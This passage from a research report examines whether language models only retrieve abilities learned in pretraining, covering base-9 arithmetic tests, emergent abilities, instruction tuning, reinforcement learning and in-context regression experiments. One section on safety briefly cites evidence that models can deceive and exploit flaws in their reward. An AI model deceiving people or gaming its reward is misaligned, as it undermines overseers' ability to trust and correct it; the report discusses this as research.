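| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops in their usual places or swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy on base-9 addition fits neither pure recall nor a general ability to add. A model that only recalled sums from base-10 text would get almost nothing right, while one that had learned to add in any base would do as well as it does in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist to different degrees. The chess result is closer to pure recall. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so GPT-4's 53.6% accuracy at judging legality is hardly distinguishable from guessing, even though it always gave the swapped pieces' positions correctly.

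Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the original tasks and the changed versions. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 82.3% on sums in base 8, 23.4% in base 9, 38.4% in base 11 and 63.0% in base 16. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary arithmetic, but programmers use 8 and 16 much more often, so people write about them more. The changed versions might still be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and people would probably slow down too.

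A model can also score lower because it misunderstands the instruction. An early version of Claude scored 99.8% on addition in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, but it passed the check question less than half the time. It may have missed the change of base and added in base 10 as usual.

Memorising individual sums cannot explain the base-10 results either, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit additions right. In base 9, it got 14.6% right. GPT-4 seems more likely to have had an addition procedure that worked best with the carries it had seen in training.

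Examples reduced the gap considerably. With one worked example, GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%, which again looks like the retrieval of an existing skill. In base 9, accuracy rose to 48.1% with one example, 67.0% with two and 88.4% with 16. The Bayesian account could attribute this slower rise to a lower prior for base 9, but identifying the task was probably not the main difficulty, because the prompt already named the base and GPT-4 had mostly passed the check question. The worked steps in the examples may have shown GPT-4 how to carry at nine. The improvement also suggests that a score without examples can greatly understate any limit that pretraining sets on what models can do.

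GPT-4 had similarly moved away from ordinary sums when Lin and Lee gave it an operator that adds one to the total. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested six newer models on sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. These models also gave the ordinary answer less often as the number of examples grew.

### Reasoning models close the gap on easier versions

The tests of 2022 and 2023 used models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that such models would keep traces of their training to predict text. It predicted that they would do better on tasks that are common in the training text, and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same researchers, McCoy, Yao and colleagues, repeated some of their tests with o1-preview,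 an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

One study compared common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, the common acronym task used the first letter of each word, while the rare one used the second. Five older models did much better on the common versions of at least some tasks, but o1-preview did about equally well on both, scoring 100% on the common acronym task and 99.9% on the rare one.

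Scores so close to the maximum could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. When the encoded messages were less likely, it decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 places, which is common online, better than one with a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on rare acronyms and ciphers than on common ones, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. The extra tokens are consistent with o1-preview having a general method that is harder to apply to rare cases, since a person might also take longer over an unfamiliar calculation.

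The likelihood of the answer had a clearer effect. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* gives an example of how this can happen, in which GPT-4o had to move the letters of "udnler coptzh" back three places to get "rakibo zlmqwe". The model described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first nonsense word with an English one. It had not memorised this item, and it decoded the second word correctly. A bias towards familiar text can therefore cause errors even when the model can otherwise carry out the procedure.

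Better instructions can partly make up for a task being unfamiliar. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which has models write instructions for a task, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decoded shift ciphers better at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 than at other shifts. The model-written instructions helped more with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting, but GPT-4o got worse at shifts of 10.

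Models' remaining weakness in ordinary arithmetic depends on how much working they write out. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that recent models added very well with or without extended reasoning, but did very poorly on multiplication and division without it. Reasoning models did better but needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. This fits the idea that models can work out answers they haven't memorised through a longer series of familiar steps, but it doesn't show whether they still do better on common numbers.

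*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the base-9 test. Eight open-weight reasoning models added and multiplied numbers of up to ten digits in bases 7 and 10. A problem counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts. All eight models solved every base-10 addition, but they left an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplications unsolved.

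That contrast exaggerates the effect of familiarity, because the operation differs as well as the base, and long multiplications are hard in any base. But the models solved fewer multiplication problems in base 7 than in base 10, so the base seems to matter. Liu and colleagues limited mathematical responses to 10,240 tokens, which may have cut off some long calculations. The largest model they tested has 120 billion weights, and the strongest systems of 2026 may do better.

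A single attempt can greatly understate what these models can do. On three-digit additions in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of the problems on the first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts. On six-digit multiplications in base 7, a model with 14 billion weights rose from 14% to 84%. Guessing could hardly produce so many correct answers to six-digit multiplications, so that model must have had a usable procedure that it often carried out incorrectly.

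## Are emergent abilities only in-context learning plus memory?

Familiarity and memorised text can't easily explain why a large model can do something that a smaller one, trained on much the same text, can't do at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Performance stays close to chance up to some model size, then rises well above chance. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until it reached 13 billion parameters. On a one-shot test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 never beat chance, but PaLM did at 540 billion parameters.

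Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), at TU Darmstadt and the University of Bath, proposed a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* According to the University of Bath (2024), they ran thousands of experiments and concluded that in-context learning, memory and proficiency in language together account for what models can and can't do. They attribute models' ability to answer questions about social situations without being trained to do so to in-context learning, whereas earlier researchers had credited the models with knowledge of social situations. On their account, instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without examples in the prompt.

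### How one ability could produce many jumps

Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompts to measure many of the emergent abilities they reported. A model that can't use demonstrations may fail such a test even if it knows the subject. If larger models make better use of demonstrations, their scores could rise on many tests at once, and one growing ability would look like dozens of new ones. The abilities measured by these tests depend on in-context learning almost by definition. The claim is bolder for instruction-tuned models, which can do many tasks without demonstrations.

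An experiment described in a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, supports a link between in-context learning and sudden gains. Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, with and without some English text mixed in. The two models predicted Basque text equally well, but the one trained without English lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 training steps, and its scores on multiple-choice tests never rose sharply. The other model's scores jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The weights of the model trained without English also moved much further from their starting values, so it may have lost other abilities too.

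Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring. The survey gives accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Those accuracies would then correspond to p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, a much steadier rise. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities disappear when the scoring gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues reply that some jumps survive such scoring. They also describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained at least 200 small networks at each of several sizes. Near the size where a jump occurs, some runs succeeded and others failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, even though the typical result changed abruptly.

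The scoring explanation and the in-context learning explanation can both be true, since the ability to use a prompt might improve gradually. Memory probably explains growing factual knowledge better than growing skill at mathematics. The survey reports that as Pythia models got larger, their answers to trivia questions followed the frequencies of related phrases in the training text more closely, while this dependence weakened on word problems and translation.

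### Do instruction-tuned models do only what base models could do with examples?

If instruction tuning only lets a model use in-context learning without examples, a tuned model should succeed and fail at the same tasks as its base model does when given examples. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models from the base versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The main models each trained on 20,000 examples from a mixture of 37 tasks, which the researchers had rewritten as instructions.

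Their most original test, SampleGen, tries to separate understanding an instruction from doing the task. They trained some models to write two solved examples of the task before answering a question. They also gave these examples to the base model. If the base model then does well, the tuned model must have understood the instruction well enough to produce useful examples, and the base model must have been able to do the task with their help.

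These are the percentage scores of the 13-billion-parameter models on six tasks that the instruction tuning did not cover. Wei and colleagues had classed three of these tasks as emergent: social questions, logical deduction and strange stories.

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, correct examples | Base, SampleGen's examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
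| Primary-school word problems | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 21.2 | 26.6 |
| Strange stories | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 39.8 | 50.2 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Judging causes | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

The tuned model does well on the same tasks that the base model does well on when the base model is given correct examples, and its scores are never clearly higher. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning added no fundamentally new abilities. The results on word problems fit this conclusion best. Without examples, the base model scored 0.7% where guessing would give 25%, so it was evidently not choosing from the options. Two examples written by SampleGen raised its score to 52%. As with GPT-J's sums, they probably brought out an ability the model already had. However, SampleGen had the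 test question when it wrote the examples, so they could have included part of the solution.

#### What the correlations measure

To compare the models across 21 tests, Bigoulaeva and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the tests by each model's score and measures how well the two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tests, and the coefficient ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The researchers report a significant correlation between tuned models and base models given examples, for both model families and both LLaMA sizes. Their published scores for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models give a coefficient of about 0.68.

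Some of that agreement comes from combining very different tests. The base model without examples can do almost none of the tasks, yet its scores still correlate at about 0.46 with the tuned model's. Guessing earns 50% on some tests and 14% on others, so two models that only guessed would tend to score higher on the same tests. This doesn't explain all of the agreement, because subtracting the guessing rate on the 15 tests with a fixed set of answers still leaves a correlation of about 0.67.

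A comparison across model families raises a stronger objection. The tuned LLaMA model's ranking has a correlation of about 0.65 with that of the base Mistral model, which a different company pretrained. This is almost as high as its correlation with the ranking of its own base model. The two companies' training texts probably overlap a good deal, so the models may share the same limits. But some tests may simply be harder for any language model. The correlations can't separate these two explanations, and they don't show that the models use the same mechanism.

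The correlation between results before and after tuning also depends on what one measures. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models with 240 million and 1 billion weights. The correlation for accuracy was generally stronger in the larger model, but the correlation for confidence was stronger in the smaller one. On commonsense questions, the correlation for confidence was 0.87 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger.

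#### Where the tuned model did better

The tuned and base models differed most on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, one such test, the base LLaMA model scored 37.0% with examples, close to the guessing rate of 33%, while the tuned model scored 80.7%. SNLI was among the tuning tasks, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute such gains to the tuning data. They tested this by varying how closely the tuning tasks resembled two inference tests, QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI, in which it judges how one sentence bears on another.

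| 13-billion-weight model | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 33 |
| Base, with correct examples | 51.5 | 41.5 |
| Tuned only on generating text | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| Language understanding tasks added, except inference | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| The other inference task added too | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| The test's own task added instead | 74.4 | 64.8 |

Scores rise as the tuning tasks get closer to the test, although the researchers note that this trend is not statistically significant, which they attribute to the small number of tests. The fourth row fits their conclusion poorly. That model had no inference tasks in its tuning data, but it scored 15 points higher on QNLI than the base model did with examples, and all three training runs scored above 60%. Perhaps tuning on other tasks taught the model something it could apply to inference, or perhaps the base model already had the ability and the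 examples failed to bring it out. If the second explanation is right, a base model's few-shot score is a poor measure of what pretraining allows.

The correlations in this smaller experiment also raise doubts about SampleGen. The ordinary tuned models' scores correlated at 0.78 with those of the SampleGen models and at 0.71 with those of the base model given SampleGen's examples. But SampleGen's own answers and the base model's answers from the same examples correlated at only 0.36, which is not significant. Each correlation seems to be based on just 12 scores. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that SampleGen's answer may not depend on the examples it has just written.

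They also checked whether tuned and base models respond similarly to prompt changes. Convoluted wording lowered both models' scores on the social questions. With the most convoluted wording, the base model with examples lost about 16 points and the tuned model about 8. In another check, they replaced informative labels in the prompt, such as "Premise", with neutral ones, such as "Input 1". Scores usually fell, but on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, SampleGen rose from 76% to 89%, while the base model with examples fell from 81% to 61%. That result comes from a single training run.

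The researchers also did not check whether any test items had been in the pretraining data. Memorised items could raise both models' scores and so strengthen the correlation. Output problems can weaken it. Their tuned Mistral model often added irrelevant text or marked every option with an emoji, and it scored 1.9% on the word problems, compared with 62.3% for its base model with examples. Such a low score is weak evidence about whether the tuned model could do the mathematics.

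#### Other evidence about instruction tuning

Other studies also found that instruction tuning adds little knowledge. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* reports that a light form of tuning mostly teaches a model how to begin a response and what style to use, while tuning all the weights can damage the model's existing knowledge. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained only on responses, without the instructions, could still follow a wide range of instructions. Pretraining must therefore already have given them much of this ability.

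Following instructions may not be the same ability as learning from examples. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that weakening the effect of instruction tuning improved models' few-shot performance but made them somewhat worse at following instructions. If both were one ability, we might expect them to improve or worsen together. A single ability could still explain the result if strong instruction tuning gives models conversational habits that interfere with prompts full of examples.

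### What remains unexplained

Even if tuned models use only the in-context learning of their base models, how much this explains depends on what in-context learning is. Pan and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly at task learning, not task recognition. So if emergent abilities come from in-context learning that improves with size, they may come from task learning, the part that looks least like retrieval. Berti and colleagues also describe work that found attention heads for handling abstract patterns in several recent model families. The GPT-2 models tested in that work lacked robust heads of this kind and did poorly on the same kind of task. This suggests that the ability to infer a rule from examples may itself be emergent.

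Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that the mechanism of in-context learning is an open question. They say that models extrapolate from their pretraining data, and reject the idea that models only recall it. But they don't specify how far models can extrapolate. They cite failures at base-9 addition as evidence of a limit, though GPT-4 largely overcame that failure when given 16 worked examples. If successes count as extrapolation and failures count as its limit, we can't use the claim to predict which tasks a model will fail at.

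### Can reinforcement learning take a model beyond its pretraining?

Developers train reasoning models much more heavily than Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained theirs, so the pretraining limit might not apply to reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. The method therefore seems to strengthen only solutions that the model already finds occasionally.

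Researchers test this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model initially solves each of two test problems on 5% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 5%, and its average pass@100 is 99.4%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem on 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its much greater reliability on the first problem raises its average pass@1 to 45%, but losing the ability to solve the second lowers its average pass@100 to 50%.

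*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on several mathematics tests when given few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current reinforcement learning methods mostly preserve the range of problems the base model can solve. These results fit the retrieval view well, since the training seems to make solutions the base model can already produce easier to reach.

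But a base model that makes hundreds of attempts can get the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this measure, reinforcement learning helped at every value of k. The result depends on judging the reasoning reliably, which is harder than checking a numerical answer.

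Longer training may also matter. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. The results may conflict because the studies used different problems. *The Invisible Leash* mentions the suggestion that base models match models trained with reinforcement learning only in subjects they know well from pretraining, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems just beyond what the base model can do.

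There is clearer evidence that help from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Reward Modeling* cites a finding that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k where reinforcement learning did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two methods. Its procedure finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, gives a little guidance from a teacher so that some attempts succeed, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. The trained models could solve problems that they couldn't solve before within the sampling budget. This suggests that pretraining need not set the final limit on what a model can solve, though it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can go beyond that limit, because the guidance brought in outside information.

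Going beyond the base model is hard to define precisely. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving at least one problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. But language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any answer that fits within its length limit. By that definition, almost nothing could count as expansion. Fixing the number of attempts makes the test meaningful, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If a base model solves a task once in a million attempts, it seems odd to say that it could already do the task.

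When researchers know the pretraining data, they can check whether a strategy was there from the start. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge* uses an artificial task in which each pretraining item contains one basic step for expanding or contracting symbols, and the reinforcement learning problems come from many expansions in a row. Researchers can then see which longer strategies reinforcement learning selects and shortens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work suggesting that reinforcement learning extends a model's range only if earlier training has supplied the basic skills. A strategy built from such skills could count as a new ability or as a composition of old ones, as could a task learned from a prompt.

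### Does the theory make large models safe?

The Darmstadt and Bath researchers concluded from their theory that language models, in the words of the University of Bath's announcement, "pose no existential threat to humanity" and remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi addresses the fear that larger models will acquire dangerous skills, such as autonomous planning, that nobody predicted. He argues that if apparent new skills are in-context learning, models need clear instructions or examples for all but the simplest tasks, so they can't develop and pursue such skills by themselves. He recommends that policymakers concentrate on existing harms such as fake news.

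His co-author Gurevych was more cautious. In TU Darmstadt's announcement, *LLMs* (2024), she says the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence doesn't support the emergence of the complex thinking associated with particular threats. The 2025 follow-up argues that concerns about existential risk are overstated, because extrapolation extends existing patterns and doesn't produce truly novel steps of inference.

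This conclusion goes well beyond the experiments. A model that needs instructions can still be dangerous if someone gives it harmful ones, or if it is told to pursue a broad goal and chooses harmful steps towards it. Those steps need not be new, because pretraining text contains a great deal about deception and breaking into computers, and the follow-up describes extrapolation from such data as "undeniably powerful". Tayyar Madabushi accepts that people can misuse models, but nothing in his argument limits that misuse to harms like fake news.

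The theory doesn't make models predictable either. Even if every new ability comes from in-context learning, researchers still have to find out which tasks the next model can do with it. Control is also less certain than the announcement suggests. Berti and colleagues review evidence that models can deceive and exploit flaws in their reward, and that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more widely. In-context learning might contribute to such behaviour, but that would not make the behaviour safe.

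Berti and colleagues also object that newer models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, have made the 2024 findings less relevant. High scores alone can't refute the theory, since a model might reach them by making better use of what it learned in pretraining, but they do count against the forecast in Bath's announcement that models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". That forecast was about what would happen as models grew larger, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning. Still, anyone who based policy on it would have missed the change.

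A pretraining limit could still be useful for safety if it were real. Developers could sample a base model many times to look for rare dangerous abilities before reinforcement learning made them reliable. Finding none would be reassuring only if they sampled enough times and later training did not add abilities from a stronger model.

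## What do models do when every training task is known?

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's pretraining text, so it is hard to tell whether the model has gone beyond them. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a set of tasks, training a small transformer only on those, and testing it on a task outside the set. These experiments can show whether training on a fixed list of tasks limits a transformer to choosing from that list. The networks are far smaller than language models and mostly read numbers or arbitrary symbols, so we can't infer from them what GPT-4 does.

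### Fitting a line from the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions. Each function multiplies 20 input numbers by 20 hidden coefficients and adds up the products, which we can write as w·x. For every training prompt, they drew a new set of coefficients w and some random inputs, and listed each input with its output:

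```
x1, w·x1, x2, w·x2, ..., xk, w·xk, x(new)
```

The network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Over 500,000 steps, it trained on 32 million prompts, each with its own w.

The outputs contained no noise, so 20 examples were enough to determine the 20 coefficients. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, then made no error. Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that always answering zero would give an error of 1. On new functions, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

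The network can't have done this by finding the most similar w from its training. Even the best of 32 million random vectors would give an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 vectors. The best of these would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network did nearly as well as before. It may still have blended several stored vectors, since a blend can be closer to a new vector than any of its parts.

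The network's method also had limits, as it handled coefficients on an unfamiliar scale much better than inputs on an unfamiliar scale. When Garg and colleagues tripled the coefficients, the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.028. When they tripled the inputs, it rose to 0.58, even though both changes make the outputs larger by the same factor.

### Choosing from a list or fitting any line

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested the blending explanation directly in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew a fixed list of M coefficient vectors and built every training prompt from a vector on that list. The functions had eight inputs, the prompts had up to 16 examples, and the outputs included random noise with variance σ² = 0.25.

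The best possible predictor for this training is a list predictor, which applies the fixed-list form of Bayes' rule from the start of this report. Its estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of the vectors on the list:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs in the prompt and the outputs wᵢ would give. The weights p add up to 1, and vectors that fit the prompt badly get weights close to 0.

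The alternative is ridge regression, which ignores the list:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, one per row, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with the coefficients pulled towards zero, and the pull matters less as examples accumulate. Ridge regression is the best predictor if the coefficients can be any numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution.

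The two predictors disagree even in a small case. Suppose each function has one input and one coefficient, the slope, and the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3. A prompt comes from a new slope, 1.5, and happens to have no noise. It contains the pairs (1, 1.5) and (2, 3), and the task is to predict the output at 3, which should be 4.5.

The squared differences add up to 0.5² + 1² = 1.25 for slope 1 and 1.5² + 3² = 11.25 for slope 3. The list predictor therefore weights the two slopes in the ratio e^−2.5 to e^−22.5, so slope 1 gets almost all the weight. With one input per example, the ridge formula is the sum of x × y divided by (the sum of x² plus σ²), which gives 7.5 ÷ 5.25, or 1.43.

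| Examples seen | List predictor: slope | Answer at 3 | Ridge: slope | Answer at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 3.11 | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.43 | 4.29 |

More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 4.5, while the list predictor would stay at 3 and become more certain of it.

Raventós and colleagues compared their trained networks with both predictors. With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the networks behaved like the list predictor, doing as well as possible on the listed tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, they behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the list predictor could.

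The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, training on more prompts from the same list made the networks behave more like the list predictor, as expected. Above it, more prompts made them behave more like ridge regression, even though each task on the finite list appeared thousands of times. At 32,768 tasks, the network matched ridge regression even on functions halfway between two functions on the list.

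This is surprising because training always rewards the network for matching the list predictor. Once the networks moved away from it, they made larger errors on the listed tasks than necessary. That imperfect fit let them handle new tasks, and Xie and colleagues' account rules this out only for a perfectly trained model. In their test, a model trained on just five concepts failed on new ones, and these networks also failed on new tasks when the list was that short.

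Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks were still choosing from the list but had stored it imprecisely. They modified the list predictor by replacing each vector with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

The threshold depends on the network and the problem. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller network, so extra capacity seems to let a network keep using a longer list of training tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 inputs to 33,000 at 16 and 66,000 at 32. But the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the training list can't have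 come close to covering it.

### Would longer training bring the list back?

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* argues that a network looks as if it can fit any line when it has not finished learning its list of training tasks. The paper studies the same regression problem using kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between a new prompt and the training prompts. Unlike a transformer, a kernel method cannot develop new internal features during training, so its learning is much easier to analyse.

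As the number of training prompts grows, the kernel method goes through three phases. It first predicts from the average of the training tasks, regardless of the examples in the prompt. It then uses the examples and does well on new tasks. Finally, it learns the individual training tasks, and its error on new tasks rises again.

The paper explains this order by writing the list predictor as a sum of simple and complicated terms. The kernel method learns the simple terms first. If the training tasks average zero and vary equally in all directions, the first useful terms give approximately:

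prediction ≈ c × [y₁(x₁·x_new) + … + y_L(x_L·x_new)]

This formula adds up the example outputs, weighting each by how closely its input aligns with the new input, and c is a constant. On average, the result is the right answer multiplied by L ÷ (L + d + 1), where L is the number of examples and d is the number of values in each input. This fraction is 0.96 with 96 examples and three values per input, and 0.64 with 16 examples and eight values. The formula works for any linear task because it contains nothing specific to the list of training tasks. Information about particular tasks appears only in the more complicated terms, which the method learns later.

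On this account, the number of training tasks matters less than their arrangement. A bell curve is fully described by its average and spread, so a model has little else to memorise when the list of tasks closely resembles one. A random list usually needs many tasks to resemble a bell curve, though a carefully chosen list may need very few. The paper used four tasks with three inputs each, arranged like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed random features learned to predict new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four training tasks even after a billion training prompts.

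The theory also correctly predicted a result in transformers. With 256 ordinary random tasks, transformers first approached ridge regression and then memorised the tasks. When the researchers kept 256 tasks but adjusted them to remove the first irregularities that should help memorisation, the transformer never memorised them during training.

Raventós and colleagues had doubted that incomplete training was a sufficient explanation. They trained small networks for two million steps, four times as long as usual, and the threshold stayed where it was. Networks with short lists moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, but those above the threshold kept moving towards it. The kernel theory implies that these networks would eventually move away from it too, perhaps after far more training than anyone has tried. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*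 (2026) reports that training networks on sequences of symbols for 100,000 steps instead of 30,000 slightly favoured retrieval.

The existing experiments can't show what endless training would do. But even if the kernel theory is right, it doesn't support task retrieval as an account of the middle phase, because a network that hasn't yet learned the individual training tasks can't solve a new problem by choosing one of them.

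### Sequences of symbols

The same division appears when networks predict symbols instead of numbers. In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it, so a table of these probabilities defines a task. A network trained on a fixed list of chains could identify which one produced the prompt and use its table. Or it could estimate the probabilities by counting the transitions in the prompt. If B followed A in six of eight cases, it would predict B after A with a probability of about 0.75.

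*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) finds that choosing a table from the training list generally works better than the counting method on chains from that list and worse on new ones, especially when the prompt is long. A longer prompt improves the counting method's estimates, but the list still has no correct table for a new chain.

Choosing from the list takes far fewer symbols than counting when the right chain is on it. This is because telling known chains apart requires much less evidence than estimating every entry in a table. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared ideal versions of the two methods on a list of 128 chains. The list method came close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while counting needed about 10,000 to become comparable.

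*A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* (ICML 2026) analyses when a transformer should use each method. With few training chains, the best predictor selects the one that fits the prompt, and its error falls exponentially as the prompt grows. A two-layer transformer can do this. As the number of training chains grows, the best predictor for the list of chains becomes more like counting. The limits of the architecture can also lead a network to count, because counting uses less capacity than storing a long list of tables.

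This last result makes the change in behaviour easier to explain than in the regression experiments. If a list is long enough to contain something close to every possible chain, choosing from it and counting give nearly the same predictions, so we can't distinguish them by testing accuracy. The regression result is stronger evidence against retrieval because, at the threshold, the list predictor was still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

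*Task Vector Geometry* extended the comparison to chains in which each symbol depends on several earlier ones. The change from one method to the other appeared whenever the prompt was long enough to estimate the chain. With eight symbols and a dependence on the last three, there are 512 possible contexts, so a prompt of 192 symbols can't include them all. When each symbol depends on more of the earlier ones, the prompt doesn't contain enough information to replace the list.

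### Functions of a different kind

In the regression experiments, a new task was another linear function with coefficients drawn from the same distribution. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied how transformers handle a new kind of function. They trained the models on mixtures of function families, including straight lines, waves, and linear functions in which only two of the 20 coefficients were nonzero.

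The networks were very good at identifying which family of functions a prompt came from. A network trained half on ordinary linear functions and half on linear functions with two non-zero coefficients did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. Networks trained on only one family did poorly on the other, even though both families are linear.

The networks did much worse on functions outside these families. Yadlowsky and colleagues added a line and a wave in different proportions. When one of them dominated, the network treated the sum as that kind of function and made reasonable predictions. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic, even though it predicted lines and waves well separately. This counts against the idea that a network that learns several tasks automatically learns every simple combination of them.

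The network handled rare functions better than unfamiliar ones. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network still predicted well at some fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions failed as the frequencies became extreme.

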